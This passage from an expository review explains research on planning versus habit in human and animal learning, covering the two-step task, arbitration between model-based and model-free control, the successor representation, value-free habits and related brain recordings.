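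A single weight also doesn't show whether a person's planning is strong or her habits are weak. Suppose planned values influence one person's choices with strength 2 and stored values with strength 3, so her weight is 2/5 = 0.4. Another person plans just as strongly, but her stored values have strength 1, so her weight is 2/3. It therefore helps to give each kind of value its own strength, as in the model that *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) fits to choices in the same task. Researchers also dispute whether the task misclassifies people, partly because changes to its structure alter what each strategy predicts, as *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) explains.

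### A striatum that seems to know the map

Daw and his co-authors had expected activity in the ventral striatum to reflect only past coins, not the game's structure, even in people whose choices showed planning. On the standard account, this activity follows a reward prediction error that comes from a separate model-free learner.

Instead, the signal fitted better when the predictions behind it were partly model-based. Participants who gave planning more weight in their choices also had a more model-based signal in the right ventral striatum. This relation accounted for 28% of the variation across the 17 participants. A separate analysis of activity at the start of each round found no interaction between reward and transition in the group as a whole, but the size of the interaction in each person again varied with that person's choices. In a 2012 review of such findings, Doll, Simon and Daw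 called it puzzling that signatures of model-based computation were pervasive in the regions that researchers had assigned to model-free learning.

The scanner measures blood oxygen, though, and the striatum receives input from the cortex as well as dopamine from the midbrain. So the model-free part of the signal could come from dopamine and the model-based part from somewhere else. Daw and colleagues therefore recommended recording dopamine directly in animals performing a similar task.

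### Learning a map for no money

The year before, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for the state prediction error in a human version of the unrewarded maze. Eighteen people played 80 rounds of a two-choice game in the scanner, pressing the buttons shown on the screen and winning nothing. During a break they learned which final pictures would pay 0, 10 or 25 cents. They then played 80 more rounds, choosing freely for money.

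On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 participants took the better option, which is weak evidence because guessing would produce 13 or more about one time in twenty. A better test used the order of events. Everyone had seen transitions in the same overall proportions but in a different random order, and a learner who updates after each transition gives more weight to the latest ones. The model should therefore predict a person's later choices best when it learns from the order that person saw. Gläscher and his co-authors shuffled the orders 1,000 times, and 99.6% of the shuffles fit the choices worse than the true orders did.

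The intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, and the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the state prediction error. People whose right parietal activity followed this error more closely during the unpaid rounds made better choices when the paid rounds began. The prefrontal signal had no significant relation to these choices. Both signals might reflect surprise in general, so Gläscher and his colleagues compared them with the size of the reward prediction error, whatever its sign, since an unexpected prize is at least as surprising as an unexpected picture. The parietal activity followed the state error better, and the prefrontal activity did so by a more lenient statistical standard. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021), a study with 28 people in the scanner, again found reward errors in the ventral striatum, and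 state errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes.

Gläscher and his co-authors also used a hybrid of planned and stored values, but they let the weight on planning decay during the paid rounds, from about 0.6 at the start to about 0.1 after twenty rounds. The two-step task showed no such trend. The difference makes sense because Gläscher's prizes never changed, so stored values could soon become accurate, while the payoffs in the two-step task kept drifting and making stored values out of date. Both results are therefore consistent with the 2005 uncertainty rule, but neither experiment measured the process that sets the weight.

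### Comparing track records

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed such a process and looked for it in the brain. The 2005 rule required a probability distribution for every value in each controller. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, explain that an arbiter that needed a lot of computation would cancel the savings from not planning. The 2014 model needs only a running record of each system's recent errors, which the brain has to compute for learning anyway.

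The model-free system's reliability is calculated from the average size of its recent reward prediction errors, whether the surprises were good or bad. If the largest possible error is 1 and recent errors have averaged 0.3, its reliability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The model-based system's reliability is calculated from its state prediction errors, and is high when most recent ones were close to zero. Suppose an action leads to one state nine times in ten, and the learner knows this. Its error is 0.1 on nine occasions and 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18. If the action leads to either of two states equally often, the error is 0.5 every time, even if the learner knows the odds.

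Two rates then compete. One rate, a, moves control from the model-free to the model-based system, and it falls as model-free reliability rises. The other, b, moves control the opposite way and falls as model-based reliability rises. If P is the current weight on planning, its next value is

P + a(1 − P) − bP

With made-up rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 for a setting where transitions are unpredictable, a weight of 0.6 drops to 0.6 + 0.04 − 0.18 = 0.46 after one step and settles at a/(a + b) = 0.25. If the transitions become predictable and b falls to 0.05, the weight climbs toward 0.67. So control shifts gradually, and neither system takes over completely as long as both rates are above zero.

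In the experiment, people made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens. Sometimes the transitions were nearly certain (90% against 10%), and sometimes they were 50% against 50%, which increases state errors. Lee and his co-authors also varied whether only one colour of token was worth money or all of them were, since planning is more useful when there is a single target that changes. They found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, low on the side of the frontal lobe, and in the frontopolar cortex, at its very front, tracked the reliability of both systems and the result of comparing them. The 2005 theory had suggested two other regions as possible arbiters.

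When planning had more control, these regions were less strongly coupled to the areas that carry model-free values. Lee and colleagues took this to mean that arbitration may work mainly by suppressing the influence of those values. Similarly, switching off the infralimbic cortex in rats makes habits give way to goal-directed action, so planning seems to continue while habits control behavior and to take over once they are suppressed.

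A correlation in a scanner might be a by-product of something else. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test, in which the experimenters passed weak electric currents through the scalp over the left part of the region. Excitatory and inhibitory currents shifted the balance between planning and stored values in opposite directions. The region therefore probably influences the balance, but not necessarily by comparing reliabilities, because making the computations for planning easier or harder would also change how much people plan.

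*Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) counts against this narrower reading. Its participants weighed other people's advice against their own experience, and activity on the right side of the brain related to that balance overlapped with the area Lee had found. A region that helps weigh advice as well as habits is unlikely to belong only to the planner.

### The price of thinking

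Comparing the two systems' track records ignores the reason for having one that relies on stored values, which is that it needs less time and computation than planning. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed a rule that weighs what planning could gain against the time it takes. Planning helps only if it changes the choice, so its benefit depends on how likely the stored values are to be wrong about which option is best. The rule values the time spent planning by the reward the person could have earned in the meantime.

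Suppose a person's stored values are 10 pence for A and 8 pence for B, and there is one chance in five that B is really worth 15 pence. Planning would reveal this, so it gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 penny on average. If planning takes two seconds and the person normally earns 0.3 pence a second, it costs 0.6 pence in lost earnings and is worth doing. If she normally earns 0.8 pence a second, it costs 1.6 pence and she should take A without planning. After long practice in a stable setting, the chance that B is better might be one in fifty, so the gain shrinks to 0.1 pence and planning isn't worth doing at either rate of earning.

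This rule produces habits without the computational noise that the 2005 theory had to assume. It also saves effort, because the search takes place only when it is worthwhile. Its main assumption is that planning gives the right answer if given enough time.

The two approaches often agree, which makes them hard to tell apart. Unpredictable transitions lower the reliability of a planner, but they also lower what a plan can achieve, so both approaches predict less planning. Their predictions differ when the prizes or the price of time change:

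| Change | Reliability rule | Cost-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for this choice grow | No change | More planning, if planning improves the choice |
| Time becomes more valuable | No change | Less planning |
| Transitions become random | Less planning | Less planning |
| Prizes stay fixed for a long time | Stored values take over | Stored values take over |

Multiplying every prize by the same number raises both systems' reward estimates in the same proportion, so it shouldn't change which system has the better record. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Wouter Kool and colleagues tested the first row. They found that people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more than stored values did. In the original two-step task, higher stakes didn't change how much people planned.

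*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, by Kool and colleagues, had shown a year earlier that planning brings little extra reward in this task, even though the task was designed to detect it. For example, if the best option at Y pays 60% of the time and the best at X pays 50%, choosing B wins an average of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 coins a round and choosing A wins 0.53. Over 201 rounds, always picking the better box instead of the worse one would gain about eight coins, worth £1.60 to a participant who kept a fifth of them. The weight of 0.39 therefore comes from people with little to gain from planning, and is weak evidence of how much they would plan if it earned them more. A later version of the task, which *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) also analyses, makes planning more profitable.

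Kim and colleagues gave 24 adults a token game in which the second choice offered either two options or four, and transitions were either predictable or random. People planned more when there were more options, although the researchers had expected extra options to overload planning and push people toward stored values. People fell back on stored values only when there were four options and the transitions were random. A rule that weighs the effort of planning against its benefit can accommodate this, since more options may also mean more to gain from a good plan. But if complexity can raise both the effort and the benefit, the rule predicts very little until someone measures the two separately.

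### Learning when planning is worth it

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, asked whether people can learn from experience which strategy a setting requires. They gave 140 students a version of the game in which each round began with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, where an alien gave them a number of points that drifted over time. Both pairs led to the same planets, so a planner who had just earned many points on the red planet would know which ship to take from either pair, while a model-free learner would know this only for the ship that had earned the points.

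For the first 125 rounds, the pair usually stayed the same from one round to the next for one group and usually switched for the other. Neither group was told this. Both groups then played 125 rounds in which the pair changed half the time. In these identical rounds, the group used to alternating pairs planned more. The difference was moderate, 0.4 of a standard deviation, and it appeared even though the students received course credit and no money for their points. Simulations had confirmed that planners earned more points when the pairs alternated but had no reliable advantage when they repeated.

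Held and her co-authors see this as people learning whether planning is worth the effort. A reliability rule could explain at least some of it. Each ship always went to the same place, so state prediction errors would have been close to zero in both groups. But when pairs alternate, the stored value of a ship is usually at least two rounds old and the aliens' points have since changed, which makes reward prediction errors larger and stored values seem less reliable. If that lower reliability carried over into the second half, the same difference would appear without anyone weighing the effort of planning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give both groups equally good stored values and vary only how much planning earned.

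### When planning trains the habits

The two systems compete for control of the next choice, but they might also help each other. The striatal result surprised Daw and his co-authors partly because a planner learns from state errors and immediate rewards, so it doesn't need a reward prediction error based on its own plans. They suggested that this error might train the other system, using the planner's estimates to update its stored values. The person could later act on those values without planning again.

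In the worked trial, a person who plans works out after the coin at Y that B is worth 0.7, although she has never chosen it. If she imagines choosing B and updates its stored value toward 0.7 with a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises from 0 to 0.35. Engineers had used this idea since the early 1990s in an algorithm called Dyna, which trains a model-free learner on experiences simulated from a model of the world. In 2014 Samuel Gershman and colleagues reported four experiments with people whose results fitted this kind of cooperation better than a contest between the two systems. It seemed that stored values controlled the choices, and that the model-based system trained those values by replaying and simulating experience.

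Planning can also help identify which choice produced a reward. Rani Moran and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a game in which people did not know at first which of two lotteries had produced a prize. Later information, combined with their knowledge of the game, let them infer which one it was. The stored value of the lottery they inferred was responsible then rose more than that of the other. The inference required a model of the game, but the learning that followed was model-free.

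Cooperation makes the two-step task harder to interpret. When a participant switches to B after a rare win, she may have planned at that moment or followed a stored value that planning had already changed. Daw and colleagues point out that cooperation is still compatible with the lesion results, since two systems can train each other and each still work when the other is damaged. But the test of separate teaching signals then provides much weaker evidence for separate systems, because one system's conclusions influence the other's teaching signals.

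### Pictures, places and the amygdala

Arbitration doesn't require a planner. Someone who gets coffee from an unfamiliar machine by pressing a flashing button on the left may credit the button's flashing or its position. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, reanalysing the choices of 20 monkeys from earlier experiments. On each trial a monkey looked at one of two pictures, on the left and right of a screen, to earn juice. In some blocks one picture gave juice more often wherever it appeared, and in others one side did so whatever picture was there. The monkeys had to discover which kind of block they were in, and the better and worse options swapped partway through.

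Woo and colleagues assumed that each monkey stored one set of values for pictures and another for sides, and mixed them with a weight that changed from trial to trial. They compared several measures of each system's reliability. A simple measure, the value each system gave to the option the monkey had just chosen, worked better than the size of the reward prediction error, which Lee had used for stored values. Prediction errors can mislead because even an accurate system makes a large error when a likely reward doesn't come. Suppose the picture system correctly values its choice at 0.8 and the side system, which has no useful information, values it at 0.5. When no juice comes, the picture system's error is 0.8 and the side system's is 0.5, so judging by the size of errors would shift control toward the side system. The chosen values, 0.8 and 0.5, still favor the picture system. The problem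 grows as rewards get less certain. If the better option is rewarded only 60% of the time, a perfect picture system has an average error of 0.48, barely below the uninformed system's 0.5.

Some of the monkeys had damage to the ventral striatum and others to the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure in the temporal lobe. Monkeys with striatal damage did badly when pictures mattered but about as well as healthy monkeys when sides mattered, which suggests damage to one of the learners. Monkeys with amygdala damage did worse than healthy ones in both kinds of block. In the fitted model, they began each block with a weight of about 0.18 on pictures, compared with 0.37 for healthy monkeys, and the weight then drifted toward pictures in both kinds of block. They could still arbitrate to some extent, and Woo and colleagues conclude that the amygdala isn't necessary for arbitration but sets or retains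 its starting balance and makes choices more sensitive to value.

This is the best evidence so far that a brain can lose some of its ability to balance two learners while both go on learning. But the lesioned groups had only three or four monkeys each, and the starting weight is a model quantity that no one has recorded in a brain. Besides changing the balance, the amygdala damage made choices less sensitive to both kinds of value.

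### Is the arbitrator another decision-maker?

Caltech announced the 2014 result under the title *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* and described brain areas that weigh the predictions of two systems. This description raises the old worry about homunculi, because something else might then have to choose how the arbitrator does its job.

As with the 2005 rule, the regress stops because the arbitrator does so little. Lee's keeps two averages and shifts a weight up or down, without representing A, B or the tokens. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* (2021) links this approach to the name "mixture of experts", an engineering term for a set of predictors whose outputs are each weighted. The weighting can be a smooth calculation with no moment of selection. The arbitrator would still pass the minimal test for an agent about as well as a thermostat does, since it registers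 errors, favours small ones and changes what happens next.

The cost-benefit rule is harder to apply because the arbitrator must estimate what planning would gain before doing any planning. Keramati's rule bases this estimate on the uncertainty of the stored values. The brain might also learn from experience how much planning helps in a given setting, as the students in Held's experiment seem to have done. It could then store a value for planning much as it stores one for a lever, which would make arbitration itself a form of model-free learning, though nobody has yet shown that it works this way.

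Under the 2005 rule, one controller supplies each value, so an observer can usually tell which one determined the choice. A weighted mixture can produce choices that neither system would make alone. Suppose three options have stored values of 1, 0.8 and 0, and planning gives them values of 0, 0.8 and 1. With equal weights the totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so the person takes the second option, which neither system ranks first. The first step of the two-step task has only two boxes, so it can't show whether people make such compromises.

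## Whether there really are two systems, from 2017

The weight on planning in the two-step task measures a mixture only if people use the two methods that the fitted model combines. The fitting procedure returns a weight even if a person used some other method. From about 2017, researchers found several other methods that people and rats might be using.

### Planners with a wrong picture of the game

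In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recall designing a two-step game to study habits, not to challenge the two-system theory. When they found negative effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain, they concluded that the players had misunderstood the game, so they replaced its abstract symbols and percentages with a story.

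In one version, the player is a musician who flies by magic carpet to a blue or a pink mountain and plays for genies, who sometimes give a gold coin. Each carpet normally flies to its own mountain, but strong winds occasionally force it to land at the other. Another version uses spaceships. The probabilities are the same as in the original task, and only the explanation of the rare transitions is new.

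Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, reported that people who heard such a story planned nearly all the time, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. In an earlier poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), the median weight on planning among the 45 people who played the two versions was 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships. The median had been 0.39 among the 17 players in the original study, and 0.27 among 206 people who played an abstract version in a study by Wouter Kool and colleagues.

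A planner who misunderstands the task can look as if she acts from habit. Suppose a player plans, but thinks she can learn little about the mountain where she landed from a coin won after a diversion, so she uses a learning rate of 0.2 after a diverted flight and 0.8 after a normal one. For simplicity, each mountain has one genie, and both start with a value of 0.5. She has just taken carpet A, which reaches the blue mountain 70% of the time, while carpet B reaches it only 30% of the time. She therefore estimates A's advantage over B as 0.4 times the difference in value between the blue and pink mountains.

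| Last flight on carpet A | Lead of A over B, learning rate always 0.8 | Lead of A over B, 0.8 after normal flights and 0.2 after diversions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, coin | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Normal, nothing | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Diverted, coin | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Diverted, nothing | +0.16 | +0.04 |

With a constant learning rate, the leads after a coin average out to zero, as they should for a pure planner. With the muddled rates, they average +0.06 after a coin and −0.06 after nothing. So reward seems to make her repeat her choice whatever the transition, which analysts take as the mark of model-free learning, although she has stored no value for either carpet. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners of this kind, and others who believed that one opening symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed. The standard analyses classified both as hybrids. *A note on the analysis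 of two-stage task results* shows that the opposite error is also possible, because under some conditions a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that supposedly identifies a planner.

The spaceship game gave more direct evidence than a simulation, which shows only that misunderstanding could explain the earlier results. Different opening screens in the game could mean the same thing, and a simple model-free learner should credit only the picture it chose. The small remaining reward effect was about as strong on other screens with the same meaning, which suggests that it came from a mistaken model.

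Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, tested the claim again with the magic carpets and more people, 59 students in each of two groups. The story did strengthen planning, but an effect of reward remained, even when they left out everyone who had answered a question about the rules wrongly. The carpets and lamps swapped sides at random for one group, as in the original experiment, and stayed in place for the other, so that choosing a given picture always required the same finger. The reward effect was larger when the positions were fixed, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.039 on a one-sided test), and the fitted weight on planning hardly differed between the groups.

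If the difference is real, it is hard to explain with the standard theory, because a learner who stores a value for each carpet has no reason to care which side the carpet is on. The side would matter to a learner who connects a picture to a finger movement. So Luna and colleagues may have found evidence for a second process without showing that it is the one the standard theory's equations describe.

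Critics have also disputed the brain-scan evidence, arguing that flawed analyses produced the apparent blend of planned and stored values in the ventral striatum. They have also argued that instructions that improve people's planning reduce their mental effort. This second claim challenges the cost-benefit account of arbitration, which assumes that planning takes more effort. People who understand a task through a clear story may find planning easier than the alternatives, at least in a game as simple as choosing between two carpets.

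### Practice that leaves no habit

The two-controller theory owes much to the finding that rats, after long training, often stop adjusting their behavior when the value of their food changes. For years, the evidence for this in people rested on one experiment with 31 participants, which Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009. Participants learned to press keys for snacks, then ate their fill of one of them. Those who had trained for three days cut back less on pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one day.

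de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce such an effect between 2011 and 2016, all of which failed. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal when a white rectangle warned of an electric shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participants so. On average, people cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 percentage points and barely changed their responses to the other. Longer practice did not significantly alter this.

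The next experiment replaced shocks with unpleasant noises and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials per signal. The effect of practice was close to statistical significance (p = 0.062), but the pattern did not fit a habit, because the group with the most practice did not differ reliably from the group with the least. In the third experiment, 43 people learned which key earned which coin, practising some pairings 160 times over three days and others 32 times on one day. A "stock market crash" then made some coins worthless, and the participants had to respond quickly, which should favour habits. The remaining two experiments copied Tricomi's snack procedure.

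De Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Tricomi's. They used at least 24 in each group, but they admit that most of their tasks differed too much from Tricomi's for the calculation to be a good guide.

These failures weaken the inference from rats to people, which the theory had made look easy, but they don't bear directly on the rat experiments, including the lesion results. The people practiced for three days, while some rat studies ran fifteen daily sessions. They also had advantages that no rat has. The experimenters told them which outcome had lost its value, and in the shock and noise experiments every participant could state the rules perfectly at the end. It would be rash to conclude that people have no habits, since people sometimes drive to an old address by mistake.

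These findings also change how to interpret studies of patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value, and researchers had suspected that overactive habits were the cause. But if a test shows no effect of practice, a poor score on it probably reflects a failure of goal-directed control. It was similarly unclear which of the two explained the behavior of the rats that lost their prelimbic cortex.

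Later experimenters have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* claims to produce inflexible responding in about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30% in another, and have yet to show that their measure agrees with other measures of habit.

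The app study also found, in an exploratory analysis, that people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed in the devaluation test, while model-based learning was related to neither habit nor goal-directed behaviour. The standard theory does not predict this. Claire Gillan and colleagues had already found in 2015 that model-free learning in the two-step task was not associated with insensitivity to devaluation. In the same year, Marcos Economides and colleagues found that extended training on the task made people more model-based, the opposite of what a theory that equates model-free learning with habit would predict. These tests may be noisy, but it was always an assumption that "model-free", a term for an algorithm, and "habit", a term for a result in a devaluation test, refer to the same thing.

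### Storing predictions instead of values

Another possibility is that a brain does something between planning and looking up a stored value. The best-studied candidate is the successor representation, which the computer scientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. A learner that uses it stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards. It keeps a separate record of the reward in each state, and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

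V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

M(s,s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted by γ. R(s′) is the reward there.

In a castle with six rooms, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 coins. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 1 coin. With γ = 0.9, the learner's entries for room 1 are 1 for room 1 itself, 0.9 for room 3 and 0.81 for room 5. Without discounting, all three entries are 1, so room 1 is worth 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 and room 2 is worth 1.

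The experimenter then puts the learner directly into rooms 3 and 4 several times and changes something there. The learner never passes through rooms 1 and 2 during this stage, but afterwards it must choose between them.

| Change in the later rooms | Cached values (room 1, room 2) | Successor representation | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms 5 and 6 swap prizes | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Rooms 3 and 4 swap exits | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 1, 10 |

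Cached values are wrong in both cases. The successor representation still works when the prizes change, because its entries for room 1 correctly predict a visit to room 5, where the learner has now recorded only 1 coin. It fails when the exits change, because those entries still predict a visit to room 5. The learner updates the entries much as a model-free learner updates values, by comparing the visits it expected with those it makes. Walking from room 3 to room 6 corrects the entries for room 3, but those for room 1 don't change until the learner next starts from there.

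In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people on this difference. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games in which they watched sequences of pictures that led to rewards, then rated which opening picture they preferred. After a change in the later pictures, they adjusted their preferences whether the rewards or the routes had swapped, but they adjusted more when the rewards had. They also took longer to answer after a change of routes.

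The second experiment, in which 88 people moved a figure through a castle, tested whether people are just slower to learn routes than prizes. It added a condition in which only a prize changed. A large reward appeared in a final room that the player could already reach but had had no reason to enter. This changed the best choice in the middle room, and so the best opening choice. A planner should handle this as easily as any other new prize, but a learner with stored predictions should find it harder, because its predictions are still based on where its old choices led. Significantly fewer people switched to the better opening choice than after a plain swap of prizes, and they did about as badly as when the routes changed.

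Many people did switch in the difficult conditions, though, and a pure successor representation predicts that nobody should. Momennejad and colleagues got a good fit only by mixing it with planning. They regard the mixture as a rough approximation of something more complicated, such as a brain that corrects its stored predictions by replaying past experience during rest. Their model therefore replaces one mixture with another, and it has the same problem of how to tell a blend of two methods from a third method.

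A rat with a successor representation would pass the devaluation test without planning, because it would multiply its stored prediction of a pellet by the pellet's new value. Experimenters can't use the standard two-step task to distinguish planning from stored predictions either. Most of what they had counted as evidence of planning was therefore equally good evidence of stored predictions.

### Several dimensions folded into one

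Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn generalised the complaint in a 2020 article, *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*. They accept that the two algorithms are well defined, but object to treating them as the mind's natural division, so that model-free also comes to mean habitual, automatic, quick and effortless, and model-based comes to mean goal-directed, deliberate, slow and effortful. These are separate contrasts. Working out an answer in advance is also separate from keeping a record of what leads to what, and the successor representation does both. Neither algorithm's formula specifies whether a process needs attention.

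The description of the situation also matters, and the formulas take it as given. Imagine a musician who sorts her rounds into two kinds, "the pink mountain paid last time" and "the blue mountain paid last time", and stores a value for each carpet in each kind. After enough flights, she will have a high value for carpet B whenever pink has just paid, however she got there. She will therefore switch to B after a lucky diversion to pink, as a planner would, though she only looks up stored numbers. Because the way she sorts her rounds makes her choose like a planner, she counts as model-free by her algorithm but not by her choices.

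If Collins and Cockburn are right, a single weight between 0 and 1 mixes together differences in memory, attention, understanding and practice, and two people with the same weight can differ in all four. Every model simplifies, and this one predicted how rats behaved with the lever and the magazine, which is a fair defence of using it for rats but a less persuasive one when researchers use the weight to describe a patient.

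### Habits that take no notice of reward

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a more radical change in *Habits without Values* (2019). In the standard theory a habit is a cached value, so reward creates it. In theirs, repetition is enough. Each time an animal acts in a given state, the strength of every available action there changes by

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[C − H(s,a)]

where C is 1 for the action it took and 0 for the others. The bracket is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and the action expected from past repetition, whatever its reward. No reward appears anywhere in the rule. With α = 0.1 and a starting strength of 0, ten presses in a row raise the strength of pressing to about 0.65, and they do so whether ten pellets follow or none.

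A learner like this can't find food by itself, since it would strengthen a useless action just as readily. In the full theory, a goal-directed system that does take account of outcomes selects the lever at first, and the habit system learns to repeat what the rat keeps doing. An arbiter gives the goal-directed system more influence when actions make a clear difference to reward. This helps explain why interval schedules, on which extra pressing earns little, produce habits more readily.

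Both theories of habit predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing for a food that has been devalued, but they differ on what happens during the test, when no pellets come. A cached value falls with each press, whereas a habit strength rises, so that only the goal-directed system can stop the pressing. The steady pressing of Turner and Balleine's rats fits the habit-strength theory a little better, though a cached value with a very low learning rate could also explain it. A cleaner test would get an animal to repeat an action that had never earned it anything, then see whether a habit had formed.

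Collins has since proposed a similar account of people. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a summary of her talk, describes two parallel systems: a fast, low-capacity working memory that takes account of outcomes, and a slow associative learner that does not. She supports this with a reanalysis of seven data sets from hundreds of people who learned from rewards which response went with which picture. Her models fitted the data best when they included no gradual learning of values.

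Suppose working memory retains which key was last rewarded for a triangle, so a person presses the right one of three keys on 80% of trials and each wrong one on 10%. The habit strengths then drift towards 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When the triangle is later lost from working memory, the habit still favours the right key. The habit is a record of past behaviour, but it looks like a record of past reward because working memory had already steered that behaviour towards reward. Each mistake also strengthens the habit of making it.

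Her data come from tasks with clear right answers and immediate feedback, which favor the use of memory, so they don't show that brains never store values. But the founders of the field now share the doubt. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), including Daw and Miller, used artificial neural networks to find the most general form of each component of a learning model, and fitted the results to a large set of human choices. Successful models needed several independent memories of the past. The researchers conclude that their results are evidence against all models that adjust a single reward prediction after each outcome.

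### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

The value-free account needed a teaching signal, and in 2025 Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported one in *Nature*. They trained mice to start each trial at a central port, where a burst of overlapping tones, mostly high or mostly low, indicated whether to go to the left or right port for a reward. Dopamine measured in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine accompanied the mouse's movement to the side and shrank as that movement became the expected response to the sound.

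An action prediction error should behave this way. If a mouse goes left when it hears a high sound, and the strength of that response is 0.2, the error is 0.8. Once practice has raised the strength to 0.9, the same movement produces an error of 0.1. The size of the reward does not affect the error.

At first, mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned as quickly as healthy mice. The healthy mice then pulled ahead, while the others kept improving slowly. When the researchers silenced the tail in expert mice, performance dropped severely. Greenstreet and colleagues think that reward errors first lead a mouse to prefer the correct side, and action errors then stabilize that preference. Their simulations were consistent with this. Action errors alone could not teach the task, because they would strengthen a wrong turn as readily as a right one, but they helped a learner that also had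 reward errors.

This is the best evidence that a brain has a teaching signal for repetition alone, but it is weaker evidence about habit. Damaging or silencing the tail removes more than its dopamine, so a mouse might do badly afterwards because it has lost the place where it links sounds to movements. The tail is also a different region from the dorsolateral striatum, where damage makes rats sensitive to the value of their food again. And a stable response to a sound is not necessarily a habit by the devaluation test. The researchers said they were still testing whether the signal is necessary for forming habits.

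### Both kinds of value in one region

Daw, Niv and Dayan recommended in 2005 that someone record from both controllers at once. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*. They recorded from 661 single neurons over 57 sessions while two male macaques played a two-step game for juice. The neurons were in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (240), the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (187) and two parts of the striatum, the caudate (115) and the putamen (119). Researchers usually link the caudate to goal-directed control and the putamen to habit.

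The payoffs stayed the same for five to nine trials and then could change, which gave planning a small advantage. In simulations, planners earned 1.30 units of reward per trial, model-free learners 1.24 and random choosers 1.00. Both monkeys mixed the two strategies but relied more on planning.

The neural signals were not separated by region. Every area had neurons that carried planned values but not stored ones: 30% in the anterior cingulate, 19% in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 23% in the caudate and 24% in the putamen, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Another 18% of neurons in the anterior cingulate carried both kinds, compared with 4% to 8% in the other areas. The anterior cingulate also had the strongest signals for reward and for whether a transition was common or rare, and it encoded the value of the opening options before they appeared on the screen. In the caudate,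 the signals for the values of the chosen and unchosen options swapped signs after a rare transition, which suggests that they reflected where the monkey had ended up in the task.

One difference remained in the striatum, where neurons fired more for a larger current reward and less if the previous reward had been large. This pattern matches a reward prediction error, since a large reward last time raises what the animal expects this time. Such an error once seemed a clear sign of a habit learner, but a planner also has to learn how good the final options are, and Miranda and colleagues point out that both methods use the same error at that step.

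Miranda and colleagues suggest that the anterior cingulate helps to arbitrate between the two kinds of value, since it has access to both when the monkey chooses. The 2005 theory had proposed it as one of two places to look for arbitration. The recordings can't establish that it does this, though, because a region that only received the results of a decision might carry the same values. They also come from two heavily trained animals, and long training may have pushed the striatum towards planned values. Miranda and colleagues also caution that, as with the imaginary musician above, signals that look model-based could come from a model-free learner with a good way of sorting its situations.

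### Counting the systems again

The evidence on teaching signals now points to more than two systems. Brains appear to compute errors about reward, about which situation follows which, and about which action the animal takes. Lesions in rats and mice also show that an animal can lose one way of controlling its behaviour and keep another. This finding is well supported, and it isn't overturned by evidence that some people plan with a mistaken understanding of the task, or by failures to find habits in human experiments.

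The evidence is much weaker for two fully separate systems, one that plans and one that caches values. Planning seems to train the cached values. A successor representation learns something like a map, using something like the model-free rule. In the monkeys, many cells carry both kinds of value. The number of systems depends on whether one counts them by what the brain stores, what teaches it or what a lesion can remove, and there is no reason to expect the three counts to agree.

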